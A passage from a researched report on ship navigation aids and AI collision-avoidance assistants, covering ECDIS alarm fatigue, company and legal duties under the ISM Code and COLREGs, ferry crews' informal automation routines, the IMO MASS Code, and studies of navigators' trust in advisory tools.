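Part of the reason is the chart data. ECDIS sounds an alarm when the ship is about to cross the safety contour, a depth line that separates safe water from unsafe water. It can use only the depth lines stored in the chart. If these are at 10 and 20 metres, the safety contour for a ship that needs 12 metres is the 20-metre line, so the alarm can sound even when the water ahead is deep enough. In a buoyed channel with a pilot on board, such alarms are frequent and give the bridge team no new information. DMAIB also quotes a 2019 survey by Shipowners, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them. This figure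 is the share of respondents who had noticed the practice, so it doesn't show what share of alarms crews ignored.

Silencing an alarm in a busy channel may do little harm, because everyone is already watching the navigation. The investigators worried more about coastal and open waters, where an officer may be alone and tired, and alarms are less frequent and more useful. In 2011 the CSL Thames ran aground in Scotland's Sound of Mull after her officer turned towards shoal water to avoid another vessel. He was not monitoring the ECDIS, its audible alarm was disabled, and the safety contour did not suit the ship's draught.

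Officers also had doubts about checking the GPS position by hand. Plotting bearings on ECDIS is awkward, and the check seldom finds anything wrong. Only users who had experienced faulty chart data or an unannounced GPS failure fully appreciated why it was needed. DMAIB quotes a 2018 inspection of a ship that had sailed from Basra to Fujairah without verifying any of its GPS positions by eye or radar. Instead of plotting bearings, some officers laid the radar picture over the chart to see whether the coastlines matched. This is quicker and provides an independent check, but some inspectors did not accept it.

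Several masters complained that officers looked at the screen instead of out of the window, but the investigators' own observations were more mixed. In the Bay of Biscay, officers seldom looked at the ECDIS because almost nothing on it was moving. Some said they looked outside more than before because they no longer had to walk to the chart table. Officers looked at the screen more when the display became busy, which is often when there is also most to see outside.

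Training had not kept up with the use of ECDIS. The general course typically lasted 40 hours, and familiarisation with a ship's own model ranged from signing a checklist to practising in a simulator. Officers were confident using ECDIS day to day, but most could not easily explain the safety settings, and few had practised detecting a failure. Masters were reluctant to disconnect the GPS for a drill, so crews tended to discuss failures around a table instead. The investigators also found that officers were losing the paper-chart skills they would need if ECDIS failed.

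Several shipping companies prescribed ECDIS settings in their safety management systems, which made practice more consistent but could leave a ship with settings that did not suit the waters it was in. A few, mainly cruise lines, had developed new navigation routines and trained their officers in them. Others kept procedures written for paper charts. The two boards made no recommendations, but they described ECDIS as still in an implementation phase.

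### What the aids gained

None of these investigations compares accident rates before and after an aid came into use. They also cover only accidents, so they leave out ships that GPS kept off a shoal. The cases show how officers' checks can lapse, but not whether the aids led to more ship losses than they prevented.

The practical gains are large. A ship making 14 knots covers 14 miles between hourly fixes. Around the edges of Nantucket Shoals, where currents reach 3 to 5 knots, it could drift several miles before the next fix showed it. ECDIS with a working GPS shows the drift almost at once. ARPA tracks many ships in the time an officer would need to plot one or two by hand. Nearly all the masters of paperless ships in the ECDIS study said they would not go back to paper charts. They were judging by experience and convenience as well as safety, but they also knew what working with paper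 charts was like.

ARPA and continuous positioning have probably made navigation safer overall, though by an unknown amount. The case that ECDIS grounding alarms also made it safer is much weaker, because many officers had stopped listening to them.

### Where an AI assistant differs

A GPS position is either right or wrong, and an officer can check it against a bearing, a depth or another receiver. No instrument can verify a suggested manoeuvre in this way, so the officer has to assess the traffic and apply the COLREGs independently. This takes more work than reading a second receiver, which officers on the Royal Majesty did not reliably do. When navigators in the Swedish trial planned a different manoeuvre from AIM's, the difference alone did not show that either was wrong.

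An assistant may also use the same data as the instruments officers would use to check it. If it takes its tracks from ARPA, its agreement with the ARPA display is weak evidence that the tracks are correct, just as the autopilot's agreement with the GPS was weak evidence of the ship's position on the Royal Majesty. Cameras can provide an independent check, but only when the other ship is visible to them.

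The Royal Majesty drifted for 33 hours, but in a crossing encounter an officer who discovers an assistant's error may have only a few minutes to correct it. But officers meet other ships far more often than they lose GPS, so they have many more chances to compare the assistant's judgement with their own. These comparisons can also mislead, because ships often pass safely even when the advice was poor.

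An assistant that ranks risks well could avoid the main fault of the ECDIS alarms, which gave officers too many minor warnings. If it ranks risks badly in crowded water, officers will probably silence it there, and some may leave it silenced when they are alone on watch near the coast at night.

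## How does an assistant become part of a ship's standard procedure?

The company that runs the ship, rather than its officers, usually chooses and buys the assistant. It also writes the safety management system, the procedures by which crews run the ship safely. Before officers get into the habit of using the assistant on watch, the company should try it out, assess its risks, write procedures for it and train them. The master then has to include its use in the standing orders, and someone ashore should review what it records.

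### What the law requires

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which governs safety management systems, places its duties on "the Company". Ireland's *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management) Regulations, 1998* define the Company as the owner or anyone else, such as a manager, who has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. A management firm may therefore have to write procedures for an assistant that the owner bought.

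IMO's *ISM Code* (2018) requires the company to provide for safe practices and to assess all identified risks to its ships, its personnel and the environment. In its *Guidance on the Revised ISM Code Clause 1.2.2.2*, the American classification society ABS says that the duty to assess risks became explicit in July 2010 and argues that it was already implicit. The original Code (IMO, 1993) also required companies to familiarise new and transferred staff with their duties, and to identify, document and give any instructions they must have before sailing.

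These clauses don't mention any particular equipment. IMO's *The International Safety Management (ISM) Code* explains that the Code is broad because companies differ and ships operate under a wide range of conditions. A company has to assess the risks of an assistant, but it sets its own CPA limit and decides how many hours to train an officer. An auditor can ask to see the assessment but has no official figures to compare it with.

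The familiarisation clause also fits new devices poorly. It covers people who are new to the company or to a job, but not an officer who is three months into a contract when technicians install the assistant. STCW still requires that officer to know the bridge equipment and its limitations, but a company that provides familiarisation only when people join a ship may never show the officer how the assistant works.

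Under the STCW Code, the officer remains responsible for safe navigation even when there is an AI assistant on the bridge. The lookout has to be a person, so a company can't count the software as one.

A working assistant is probably one of the "available means" that Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires for a proper lookout. An officer who switches it off should therefore have a reason, such as repeated false alerts from wave tops. The assistant can't replace sight and hearing, which the rule also requires.

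Rule 2 of the COLREGs largely settles who is responsible for a decision. Under it, nothing in the rules excuses a ship, her owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules, or any precaution required by ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances. There is no exception for following a machine's advice. Officers must also take account of special circumstances that may require them to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. The assistant may have no data about such circumstances, such as steering that has been slow to respond since noon.

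Suppose an assistant suggests a small turn to port to avoid a ship crossing from starboard, the officer accepts it, and the ships collide. The officer answers for the turn, the master for how the watch was organised, and the company for its procedures and training. The owner will probably face the claim for damages and might then sue the assistant's maker over defective software, but the officer still had a duty to keep clear.

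Rejecting the advice carries a legal risk too. If the officer dismisses a timely alert and a collision follows, the recording will show the alert and when the officer dismissed it. Rule 7 requires officers to assume there is a risk of collision if they have any doubt, so a court may well ask why the alert raised none. An officer who took two bearings and found them changing quickly has a good answer, but one who dismissed the alert because the last twenty were false has a weaker one, even if most people would have done the same.

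### Trial ship, risk assessment and written procedures

No published study appears to cover every step from purchase to routine use for a single assistant, so the sequence here is based on the ISM duties and what went wrong with earlier aids.

The company's fleet managers decide whether to run a trial and on which ship. The ship should sail in the same kinds of water as the rest of the fleet, since a trial on a quiet ocean route reveals little about how the assistant performs in fishing grounds. During the trial, the officers should keep to their existing procedures so that they don't depend on the assistant before they know its weaknesses. They should also write down the vessels the assistant misses, since its own recordings can't show them.

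A short trial can't establish that misses are rare. If an assistant detects all of the first 60 small boats that the officers see, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, because a system that misses one boat in 20 has about a 5% chance of detecting 60 in a row. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 boats without a miss, or five months for a ship that meets two a day. Without any trial, the company learns about a fault only after it has installed the assistant on every ship.

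The company is also responsible for the risk assessment, though it needs the masters' knowledge of the bridge and the maker's knowledge of the software. The assessors should ask what would happen, and who would notice, if the assistant missed a boat, froze, or took its data from the same radar that officers would use to check it. They should also check the installation. On the Royal Majesty, an assessor who disconnected the GPS antenna in port and waited for the external alarm would have found within minutes that the alarm was not connected.

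The company then changes its safety management system. The new text should set out what officers may use the assistant for, which checks they still make themselves, who may change the settings, and what the officer does when the assistant fails. Masters should read it before it takes effect, because they know which parts will be unworkable on a night watch. If the company leaves the text out or keeps it very short, the officers will work out their own rules.

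### How ferry crews made their own routine

Crews did this on Norwegian car ferries with automatic crossing and docking. *Adopt or adapt?* (Aalberg, Wahl and Lamvik, 2023) describes nine days of fieldwork on six battery-electric ferries run by two companies on three routes. The researchers interviewed 33 crew members, including 19 bridge officers, and observed normal crossings, troubleshooting, handovers and coffee breaks. They recorded about a third of the interviews. The analysis relies mainly on the bridge officers.

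Automatic crossing keeps the ferry on a planned route and controls its speed so that it arrives on time. Automatic docking brings it in to the quay. Both systems carry out the manoeuvre, whereas an assistant only advises, so these officers had handed over more of their work than users of an assistant would.

The companies had supplied procedures with some key points, and the 10 to 15 navigators on each route then experimented to find the best way to sail. Near the dock, the crossing system sounds an alarm for the navigator to take over or start automatic docking. If nobody responds, it sounds more alarms and eventually stops the ferry as a safety measure. One captain explained that if he took over at the first alarm, he had to remember to accelerate to keep the system out of its manoeuvring mode. He preferred to wait for the third or fourth alarm and glide into the dock. The navigators on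 the route had discussed this, and he believed that everyone did it.

The crews also found a use for the standstill. A captain waiting for a free berth normally has to hold the ferry in place by hand, which takes constant attention. One calm evening, a crew ignored the alarms to see what would happen, and the system held the ferry still. Crews on several shifts told the researchers this story. Crews then used the standstill in queues and in fog, which left the captain free to keep a lookout. Neither the companies nor the maker had described this use in a manual or procedure.

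Aalberg and colleagues think the late takeovers probably reduced safety margins, mainly because the ferry came in faster. They are undecided about the standstill, which eases the captain's workload at a difficult moment but may affect other systems in ways the captain can't foresee. These are judgements, since the researchers did not measure approach speeds or compare incidents.

Taking over late also taught crews to treat the first alarm as a sign that they still had time, although the designers intended it as an instruction to act. If a fault near the dock required an immediate takeover, an officer used to waiting for the fourth alarm might lose the time that the first three were meant to provide.

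Training on the ferries was just as informal. A new navigator generally spent 20 to 30 hours on board with experienced colleagues. There was usually no checklist, and the captain decided when they were ready to sail alone. Only one of the three routes required a formal course in the automatic systems. The other two offered a voluntary one, but few navigators seem to have taken it. One captain complained that the company paid too little attention to whether officers understood the systems.

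One crew filled part of this gap well by requiring every newcomer to master the autopilot, automatic crossing and manual sailing, and a captain had a trainee sail both with and without the automatic system. The company had not asked for any of this. Captains also phoned each other from ferry to ferry to compare methods, in one case to discuss which of two buttons was better for starting the battery charger. Bad habits can spread this way as easily as good ones, and managers ashore may not hear about either.

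Veitch, Christensen and colleagues (2022) interviewed five operators on ferries with newly installed automated navigation for *From captain to button-presser*. The operators saw themselves moving into a backup role, pressing a button to start the automation and stepping in when something went wrong. The researchers linked this to boredom, loss of skill, stretched resources and friction within the organisation.

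For *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (2024), Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues interviewed nine designers and five navigators from two partly automated ferries, and observed work on one of the ferries. The designers saw the navigators as part of a larger control system and gave little weight to their practical skills except in the most controlled takeovers. The navigators described stepping in whenever the situation called for it. A procedure written from the designers' account would cover planned takeovers but miss many unplanned ones.

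Each of these studies had only five navigators, possibly the same five, who reported losing skill but were not tested for it. The studies also describe bored backup operators, who seem hard to reconcile with the inventive crews in *Adopt or adapt?*. Both accounts could be true of the same job, since most of the inventions concerned the last few minutes before docking, and there is little to do in the middle of an automatic crossing. An officer with an advisory tool still has to make every turn, so boredom is probably a smaller problem, but the informal learning is likely to be much the same.

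### Standing orders, alert settings and handover

The master decides how the company's procedures apply on the ship, mostly through the standing orders. These usually say when to call the master, and the assistant's alerts have to fit with them. Suppose the orders tell the officer to call if another ship will pass within a mile, but the assistant gives an alert only within half a mile. A ship due to pass at 0.7 miles requires a call but triggers no alert. An officer who has come to treat the lack of an alert as permission to carry on will not make the call. The master can set the alert to a mile, or state in the orders that the officer must call whether or not there is an alert.

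It is probably best for the company to set a permitted range for the limits, the master to choose values within it for each leg of the voyage, and the officer to change them only as the master allows. If the company fixes one value for all its ships, it will repeat a problem with ECDIS, where company settings did not always suit the waters. If nobody sets a value, the ship sails with the technician's settings. The STCW Code requires officers to plan the voyage before departure, as AMSA sets out, and the master could record the limits for each leg in that plan.

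Bridge officers already get alarms that give them little useful information. *Human-Machine Interaction Challenges for Bridge Operations in Large Passenger Ships* (Man, Brorsson and Björndal, 2023) draws on interviews and observations with 13 mariners on two Baltic ferries and interviews with four experts ashore. Officers complained that CPA alarms often repeated what they already knew, and that other alarms were irrelevant to what the ship was doing at the time. Once, the whole bridge crew gathered to trace a false sprinkler alarm. An assistant that warns about the same ships as ARPA, in a different tone and from a different screen, would add more redundant alarms. Unless someone decides before installation which of the two devices sounds, the officers will probably mute one of them.

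The officers wanted earlier help. One described changing course or speed very slightly, so early that no COLREG encounter developed. The researchers work for ABB, which sells such tools, but the wish is reasonable. A small change can be enough while the ships are far apart and no risk of collision exists, but once there is a risk, Rule 8 requires a change that the other ship can easily notice. If the TCPA limit is short, the first suggestion comes too late for the small adjustment these officers had in mind.

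The company should add the assistant to the handover checklist, and the two officers then go through it at each change of watch. At a minimum, the relieving officer needs to know:

- whether the assistant is working, and whether any camera or other sensor is out of action;
- which CPA and TCPA limits are set, and why, if they differ from the voyage plan;
- which vessels' alerts the previous officer has silenced;
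- whether the ship's route includes a suggestion that the previous officer accepted.

Skipping the third item can be dangerous within minutes. For example, an officer sees a fishing boat by eye, silences the alert for it and keeps watching it. Ten minutes later the officer goes below, and the relieving officer gets no alert even though the boat is still ahead. Silencing the alert was safe only while the officer who had seen the boat was on the bridge.

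The limits can also become unsuitable more gradually, as the ship moves into different waters. For example, an officer might lower the CPA limit to 0.3 miles in a narrow strait and forget to raise it afterwards. The next officer then gets no alert for a ship that will pass at half a mile in open water. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm was similarly left on its harbour setting.

Without such a checklist, officers will make their own reminders. Man and colleagues saw a cardboard label that officers had put up to remind themselves to switch off the stabilising fins, whose controls were some distance from the navigation screens. Such a label works while everyone on board knows what it means, but the next crew may throw it away.

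### Reviewing the data ashore

Many assistants record the traffic, their own alerts and the ship's movements. The ISM Code already requires companies to report and analyse accidents and hazardous occurrences, and to review their safety management. Recordings can add close encounters that nobody reported. They can also show how far practice has moved from the written procedure, which a company may otherwise discover only after an accident. A manager who reviewed a month of recorded dockings on the Norwegian ferries would have seen that navigators regularly waited for the third or fourth alarm, and could have asked them why.

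The fullest account of a company making an assistant part of its routine comes from Torsten Pedersen, who helped introduce the Orca AI system at the container ship owner Seaspan and now runs ship management for CMA CGM's own fleet. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that he expanded the system from limited trials to 100 ships. His team used its recordings to study arrivals and departures, when mistakes have the worst consequences. They gave captains detailed feedback on their manoeuvring and recognised those who did exceptionally well. Some of the risky patterns came from decisions by local pilots, and the company could use the data to discuss those decisions with them.

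Pedersen, an advocate of the product, says that safety improved immediately, but the article gives no figures for accidents, close encounters or anything else. Even a real improvement would be hard to attribute to the feedback. If managers speak to a captain after an unusually poor arrival, the next one will probably be better anyway, because unusually poor arrivals are rare. A comparison with similar ships whose captains received no feedback would help show whether the feedback made a difference.

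Pedersen's account also concerns arrivals and departures, when the master and often a pilot are on the bridge, so we can learn little from it about a second officer alone at sea at two in the morning. He mostly describes coaching from recordings, which a company could do with a system that never alerted the officer. His account is therefore better evidence for reviewing data than for following an assistant's advice.

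Officers who know that managers are watching may use the assistant differently, and some of the effects should be good. Captains have a reason to slow down if they expect questions about a fast arrival, and to repeat a careful approach if they are praised for it. Pedersen thinks the technology works for people with ability and motivation but is of no use to crews who are content just to be on board.

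But an officer may also start acting to improve the recorded figures. If managers count rejected suggestions, accepting a mediocre one becomes easier than rejecting it. If they count alerts, the officer can lower the CPA limit to get fewer. If they count close passes, the officer may turn away early from one ship and into a worse position with the next. In each case the figures improve, but the officer pays less attention to judging the traffic.

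No study of monitored officers has tested these effects, so nobody knows how common they are. Masters may resist monitoring. Aalberg told Norwegian SciTech News that captains would feel great uncertainty if the position lost its independence, because they have always had strong authority and control. He was discussing autonomous ships in general, but a manager who can replay every arrival also reduces that independence. The ferry navigators spoke openly to researchers about the alarms they ignored, but they might have been less open with an employer who was counting those alarms.

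### When a change of routine becomes a change of manning

So far the company and the master can make all of these decisions themselves, but they need outside approval to replace someone on the bridge with the assistant. IMO has now written rules for part of this area in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026).

IMO adopted the voluntary MASS Code for cargo ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a committee is due to restart the working group in December 2026 to plan how to gather experience with the voluntary version. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

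The preamble states that enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. The ship must have autonomous or remotely operated technology "augmenting or replacing" functions that the crew would otherwise perform. An assistant could be said to augment the lookout, and the definitions do not fully resolve this difficulty. Equipment counts as autonomous if it determines "control actions" without human intervention. Those actions include acquiring and analysing information as well as deciding and acting, so on a literal reading, software that detects and ranks ships by itself might qualify.

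Under its application clause, the MASS Code applies only where the flag state's administration considers it impracticable or insufficient for a ship to comply with the other international rules. A ship with a qualified officer and a lookout on the bridge can comply with the STCW Code and the COLREGs just as it did before it had an assistant, so the MASS Code almost certainly doesn't apply to it.

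Insurers and lawyers have read the rules in a similar way. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a note written for a marine insurer's members shortly before the Code was adopted, Crossley (2026) advised owners of conventional crewed ships to answer "Not applicable" when a form asks for the degree of autonomy. He thought decision-support tools did not change this answer unless they reduced, replaced or relocated human control. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which was based on a draft, Friedman (2026) also treated the replacement of crew functions as the defining element. She noted a tension between the draft's definition of autonomy as operation without human intervention and its requirement for human oversight.

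A company with an ordinary advisory tool could still adopt some of the Code's recommendations, such as giving no more than one alert for each situation where practicable, keeping logged data for at least 30 days, and re-evaluating the ship's description of operations when software changes. The re-evaluation is easy to overlook on a crewed ship. An update can change which boats the assistant detects without changing how the screen looks, so the officers' experience with the old version may no longer apply.

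Polaris Shipping is studying a system that would do more than advise officers. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reported in June 2026 that the company had begun working with the Korean technology firm Avikus, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and ABS to design a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier. The design would leave the bridge empty on ocean passages where traffic is light. Its aims include saving labour and improving safety.

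Polaris will use data from the ship to decide when the bridge can be left unmanned, taking into account how quickly the crew can respond. Avikus will set the technical requirements, the shipbuilder will handle any changes to the vessel, and ABS will assess safety and compliance. This is a design study, so it provides no evidence yet that such a ship can operate safely. Avikus expects unmanned bridges to be the first form of autonomous shipping on the market under the MASS Code, though it has a commercial interest because it sells the navigation system.

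The STCW Code does not allow the bridge to be left unattended at any time. South African regulations reproduced by Acts Online contain the same prohibition for the wheelhouse, and list the condition of radar and other navigational aids among the factors that determine who should be on watch. Better equipment can therefore influence the size of the watch, but someone must always be on it. Under the MASS Code, the flag state would have to approve any other arrangement. The ship would still need a responsible master, on board if any crew are, and the crew would need ample time and information to understand the situation before taking over.

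A company can also move towards this gradually without applying to anyone. It might first let the officer stand more daylight watches alone because the assistant is there, which the STCW Code permits only if its other conditions hold. Officers might then start doing paperwork while the assistant watches the traffic. The crew list would not change, but for part of the watch nobody would be looking out. An advisory tool gives no protection during that time, because its advice has no effect until an officer pays attention to it.

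On Polaris's ship the automation would have to steer, or call an officer early enough to do so. Suppose the ore carrier is making 13 knots and meets a 20-knot container ship head-on, which its sensors detect at 12 miles. If the officer takes five minutes to reach the bridge, the container ship is still more than 9 miles away, and the officer has nearly 17 minutes to act. If the ore carrier instead meets a 6-knot yacht with no AIS, which the sensors detect at 3 miles, the officer arrives when the yacht is 1.4 miles ahead and has four and a half minutes to find it, assess it and turn. At night the officer's eyes would not yet have adapted to the dark. Whether the bridge can safely be left empty therefore depends less on the usual amount of traffic than on how far away the sensors can detect the smallest boat the ship might meet.

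## What do navigators make of an assistant when they first use it?

In their first hours with an assistant, officers have not yet formed a habit of relying on it and usually have not seen it make a mistake. Researchers have studied this stage using still pictures and bridge simulators. Navigators mostly liked what they saw, but their behaviour is harder to interpret. In one experiment, they broke the COLREGs more often with a new aid than without it.

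### A survey with still pictures

Between December 2025 and mid-April 2026, researchers in Antwerp surveyed students and professionals online, recruiting them through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports that 166 people opened the survey and 66 finished it. About half of the 66 were captains or officers of the watch. Of the 62 who gave their time at sea, 31 had more than six years.

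Each participant played a master whose officer had called late about an unclear close encounter. They looked at ECDIS and AIS pictures of the traffic, then wrote down what concerned them and what they would do. The researchers then showed them the pictures again, along with a "maritime assistant's" decision and a score for how much speed and rudder had contributed to it. One encounter had a clear solution under the COLREGs, while the other was ambiguous, with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

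The researchers invented the assistant's output instead of using working software, and they made it always correct. *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) had set out the design a year earlier. Participants first answered without the assistant to provide a baseline. The researchers left out the standard usability questions because nobody would operate anything.

After each encounter, participants rated 11 statements about their trust in the assistant from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They tended to disagree with the negative statements, such as that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious (median 2), but neither agreed nor disagreed with the positive ones (median 3).

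These answers make sense for new users, who can reject the word "deceptive" if they have seen no sign of deception but need a record of performance before calling the tool reliable. Jirak and colleagues interpret the neutral scores as trust that may depend on further experience and proven reliability. But a 3 can also come from someone with a considered, middling opinion, or from someone who is bored and clicks the middle box. A median of 3 can also result from a split between enthusiasts and sceptics.

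A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations or show that trust will grow. For that, researchers would have to ask the same people again after they had used a real assistant. Comparing junior with senior officers wouldn't be enough, because more years at sea don't necessarily mean more experience with an assistant.

Trust was almost the same after the clear encounter as after the ambiguous one (p = 0.936). If average trust really was equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. This is weak evidence that trust holds up in difficult traffic, because the assistant was right both times and the pictures did not show how its advice turned out, so participants had little reason to change how much they trusted it.

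The researchers also found no significant difference in trust between age groups, or between people with more and less time at sea. The closest result was for age in the ambiguous encounter (p = 0.062). The survey had so few people that it could easily have missed a real difference. The youngest group had 10 members and the oldest 19, and a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a questionnaire. The survey therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that older officers distrust such tools.

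Participants tended to disagree that they had changed their intention after seeing the assistant (median 2). Most of them had already given the answer the researchers expected, and the assistant then gave the same one, so even an officer who follows any advice blindly would have changed nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that participants judged independently. To find out whether officers rely on an assistant, researchers need cases in which the two disagree, including some in which the assistant is wrong.

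### Using AIM in moving traffic

In the Swedish trial of AIM, navigators disagreed with real software while the traffic was moving. Aylward and colleagues had three navigators at a time sail in the same traffic from separate simulated bridges. The 19 participants worked through three scenarios, some with AIM and some without, and none sailed the same scenario both ways. There were 33 individual runs with AIM and 30 without. After each session, the researchers interviewed the three navigators together for about an hour.

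Participants called AIM a "buddy", a "co-pilot" and a "thought checker". They particularly liked the "play ahead" display, partly because it helped them judge when to return to their route. They also found AIM blunt, because it dealt only with their own ship's conflicts and not with those between other ships. They all agreed that it had no seamanship.

Most of them nevertheless wanted to use it in real life, which puzzled the researchers. This was partly because AIM was very easy to use, unlike much bridge equipment. But ease of use can make people like a tool whose advice is mediocre, and it didn't prevent every misunderstanding. In their longer report on the trial, Weber and colleagues note that some participants mistook a full 360-degree turn for an ordinary suggestion because the screen did not label it as an emergency manoeuvre.

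Weber and colleagues also looked for signs that AIM had changed what navigators did. They compared each navigator's written plan with the ship's track and AIM's suggestions, and checked the screen recordings when they were still unsure. In 11 runs, the navigator departed from the plan and did what AIM suggested, which they classed as probable influence. They classed influence as possible in 2 more runs and found no apparent influence in 16.

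That is more influence than the Antwerp participants reported, though the evidence is rough. A navigator may have changed plans because another ship did something unexpected, and reached AIM's solution without help. The researchers could check this by counting how often navigators without AIM made the same change in the same traffic. Several of the 11 changes probably affected only the timing or size of a turn, since only 7 of 58 runs, with and without AIM, ended in a different manoeuvre from the planned one.

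The report is also inconsistent about when participants could first see AIM. In one place the instructor switches it on after they have written their plans, and in another they may use it for planning. If some saw its advice while planning, their plans may have already included it, and the figure of 11 would be too low.

### When the first suggestion looks wrong

In the interviews, Aylward and colleagues noticed that navigators' reactions to AIM seemed to depend on when its suggestions conflicted with their own plans. If a conflict came early in a scenario, the navigator strongly criticised AIM and soon dismissed it, in some cases as potentially dangerous. If the early suggestions matched the plan, the navigator was more tolerant of a later mismatch.

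If this effect is real, two officers could form opposite opinions of the same assistant because of where they first used it. An officer who starts on an open sea passage would see it agree with them for days, while one who joins the ship in a crowded strait might see three odd suggestions in the first hour and switch it off. The officer who started at sea could be too tolerant of the assistant when the ship reached the strait. Early agreement in simple traffic is weak evidence of the assistant's quality, because both the navigator and the software can find the solution by applying the COLREGs.

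The finding comes from group interviews, not a controlled comparison. Participants gave their views after finishing all their runs, and could hear one another's opinions. The researchers randomised the order of the scenarios but did not control when AIM would disagree with a particular navigator.

Navigators' first impressions of AIM depended partly on the ship. Weber and colleagues recorded whether each navigator and AIM identified the same vessel as the main one to avoid. They differed in 8 of 21 cases on the ship Alpha, but in only 1 of 15 on Charlie. Participants stayed on the same bridge throughout, so those on Alpha probably had more early disagreements and also faced more ambiguous traffic. Either could explain their poor opinion of AIM. Some early suggestions may also have been worse than the later ones, which would justify the navigators' annoyance.

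A proper test would give everyone the same suggestions but vary at random whether the bad ones came early or late. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* offers some related evidence from unmanned shipping. It describes a statistical model in which people's trust at one stage of an autonomous ship's decision-making affects their trust at later stages. Its participants were observing a ship that made its own decisions, so the result may not carry over to an officer who can ignore a suggestion.

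### Trusting another ship's route

Two years before the AIM study, much the same group tested a simpler aid. In *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2020), 24 experienced navigators in Gothenburg and Southampton used an ECDIS that displayed the next seven waypoints of other ships' routes. An extra layer predicted where two ships would meet if both followed their routes at their current speeds. The aid suggested no manoeuvre, but it showed what the other ship intended to do, which officers badly want from an assistant.

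The navigators sailed six scenarios, each with three ships. In each scenario, one group sailed with the aid and a different group sailed without it. Everyone who had the aid used it. In 68 of 71 questionnaires, navigators said that the routes had improved their awareness of the situation, and in 48 they said that they had based a decision on them. At the end of the day, 17 of the 24 navigators considered the information trustworthy most of the time or always, and none chose "never".

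The researchers then replayed the recordings to see what the navigators had done:

| Measure | Without routes | With routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the other ship when acting (miles) | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Average CPA after the action (miles) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| COLREG breaches, meeting and overtaking | 0 | 3 |
| COLREG breaches, mainly crossing | 2 | 8 |

When the routes were on the screen, navigators acted slightly earlier and passed slightly further apart, both improvements. But they also broke the rules 11 times, compared with twice without the routes, although no ships collided.

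One scenario, set in the Dover Strait, suggests how another ship's displayed route can mislead an officer. A ship is approaching from starboard, and her displayed route turns away before the two ships meet. An officer who trusts the route may hold course instead of giving way. If the other ship does turn, they pass safely. But the display shows only the route loaded in her ECDIS. If her officer has left that route to avoid a fishing boat and not updated it, the prediction is wrong, and the give-way ship has lost several minutes. Meanwhile, the other officer may be waiting for the give-way ship to obey the crossing rule.

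The researchers counted an action as a breach if it went against the COLREGs when the ships were within 3.5 miles of each other and less than 12 minutes from their closest point of approach. This included manoeuvres the two officers had agreed on by radio. The researchers recorded the radio traffic but did not analyse it for each scenario, so some of the 11 breaches may have been agreed between the officers.

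Aylward and colleagues caution that they had too little data for statistical conclusions. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur only about 2% of the time if 13 independent breaches fell at random between two equal sets of runs, but these breaches weren't independent. Three navigators shared each run, each sailed several runs, and one officer's odd turn can provoke another's. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people, but it does not establish that displaying routes causes breaches.

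A trust questionnaire is not enough on its own. The navigators said they understood that the routes were for long-range planning, and they rated the risk of overreliance as considerable, but some still broke the crossing rules at close range. *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes both Swedish studies, describes the same gap between how people intend to work and how they actually work.

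### Hopes and fears

Navigators in all these studies had much the same hopes, that an assistant would confirm their decisions and show how the traffic would develop. Those in the Antwerp survey also hoped it would give young officers confidence and save time, which officers could spend on matters the assistant had no information about.

Confirmation is more useful if the officer and the assistant don't make the same mistakes. Suppose an officer choosing between two manoeuvres is right 90% of the time, the assistant is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The officer is then right 97% of the time when they agree (0.72/0.74) but only 69% of the time when they disagree (0.18/0.26), so a disagreement is a good reason to take another bearing. The AIM users enjoyed agreement most, but an officer with this assistant would gain more from pausing at a disagreement. An officer who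 had dismissed the assistant after a bad start would no longer pause.

The fears were also similar from study to study. One Antwerp participant worried that "the OOW would stop thinking by himself", and others expected junior officers to lose the ability to judge traffic, or never to acquire it. They also worried about faulty sensors, GPS jamming, distraction and more alarms on the bridge. They doubted that an assistant could cope with one encounter after another, and the simulations of AIM had shown that this is a real weakness. In the route-exchange experiment, 14 of the 24 participants rated the risk of overreliance as high or extremely high, and 17 thought navigators would probably start to judge collision risk from the ECDIS instead of by ARPA and eye.

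Most of these fears were about other people. The Antwerp participants worried about junior officers, and the AIM users about less skilled navigators who might take the easy way out. The question in the route-exchange questionnaire was about "navigators" in general. Few people seem to have said that they themselves would stop checking. The participants may have been right about themselves, but officers who see overreliance as a beginner's problem are unlikely to watch for it in their own work.

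There is very little evidence on how beginners behave. In *Digital technologies can modify the decision-making process on ship bridges*, Martelli, Longo and colleagues had four people steer a simulated ship past a bulk carrier and a sailing boat. Two were experienced masters working without the decision support tool. One made slight turns and the other slowed down, and both stayed within the COLREGs. The other two, who had no maritime background, had the tool and "unquestioningly tried their best" to copy its suggested manoeuvre. They did about as well as one of the masters.

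Those two were not typical junior officers, because they had no maritime training. With nothing else to go on, they were sensible to copy the tool. The test took place in fog, yet the paper applies Rule 15, which covers only ships that can see each other. If the fog hid the other ships, this was the wrong rule, and a complete beginner could not have known that.

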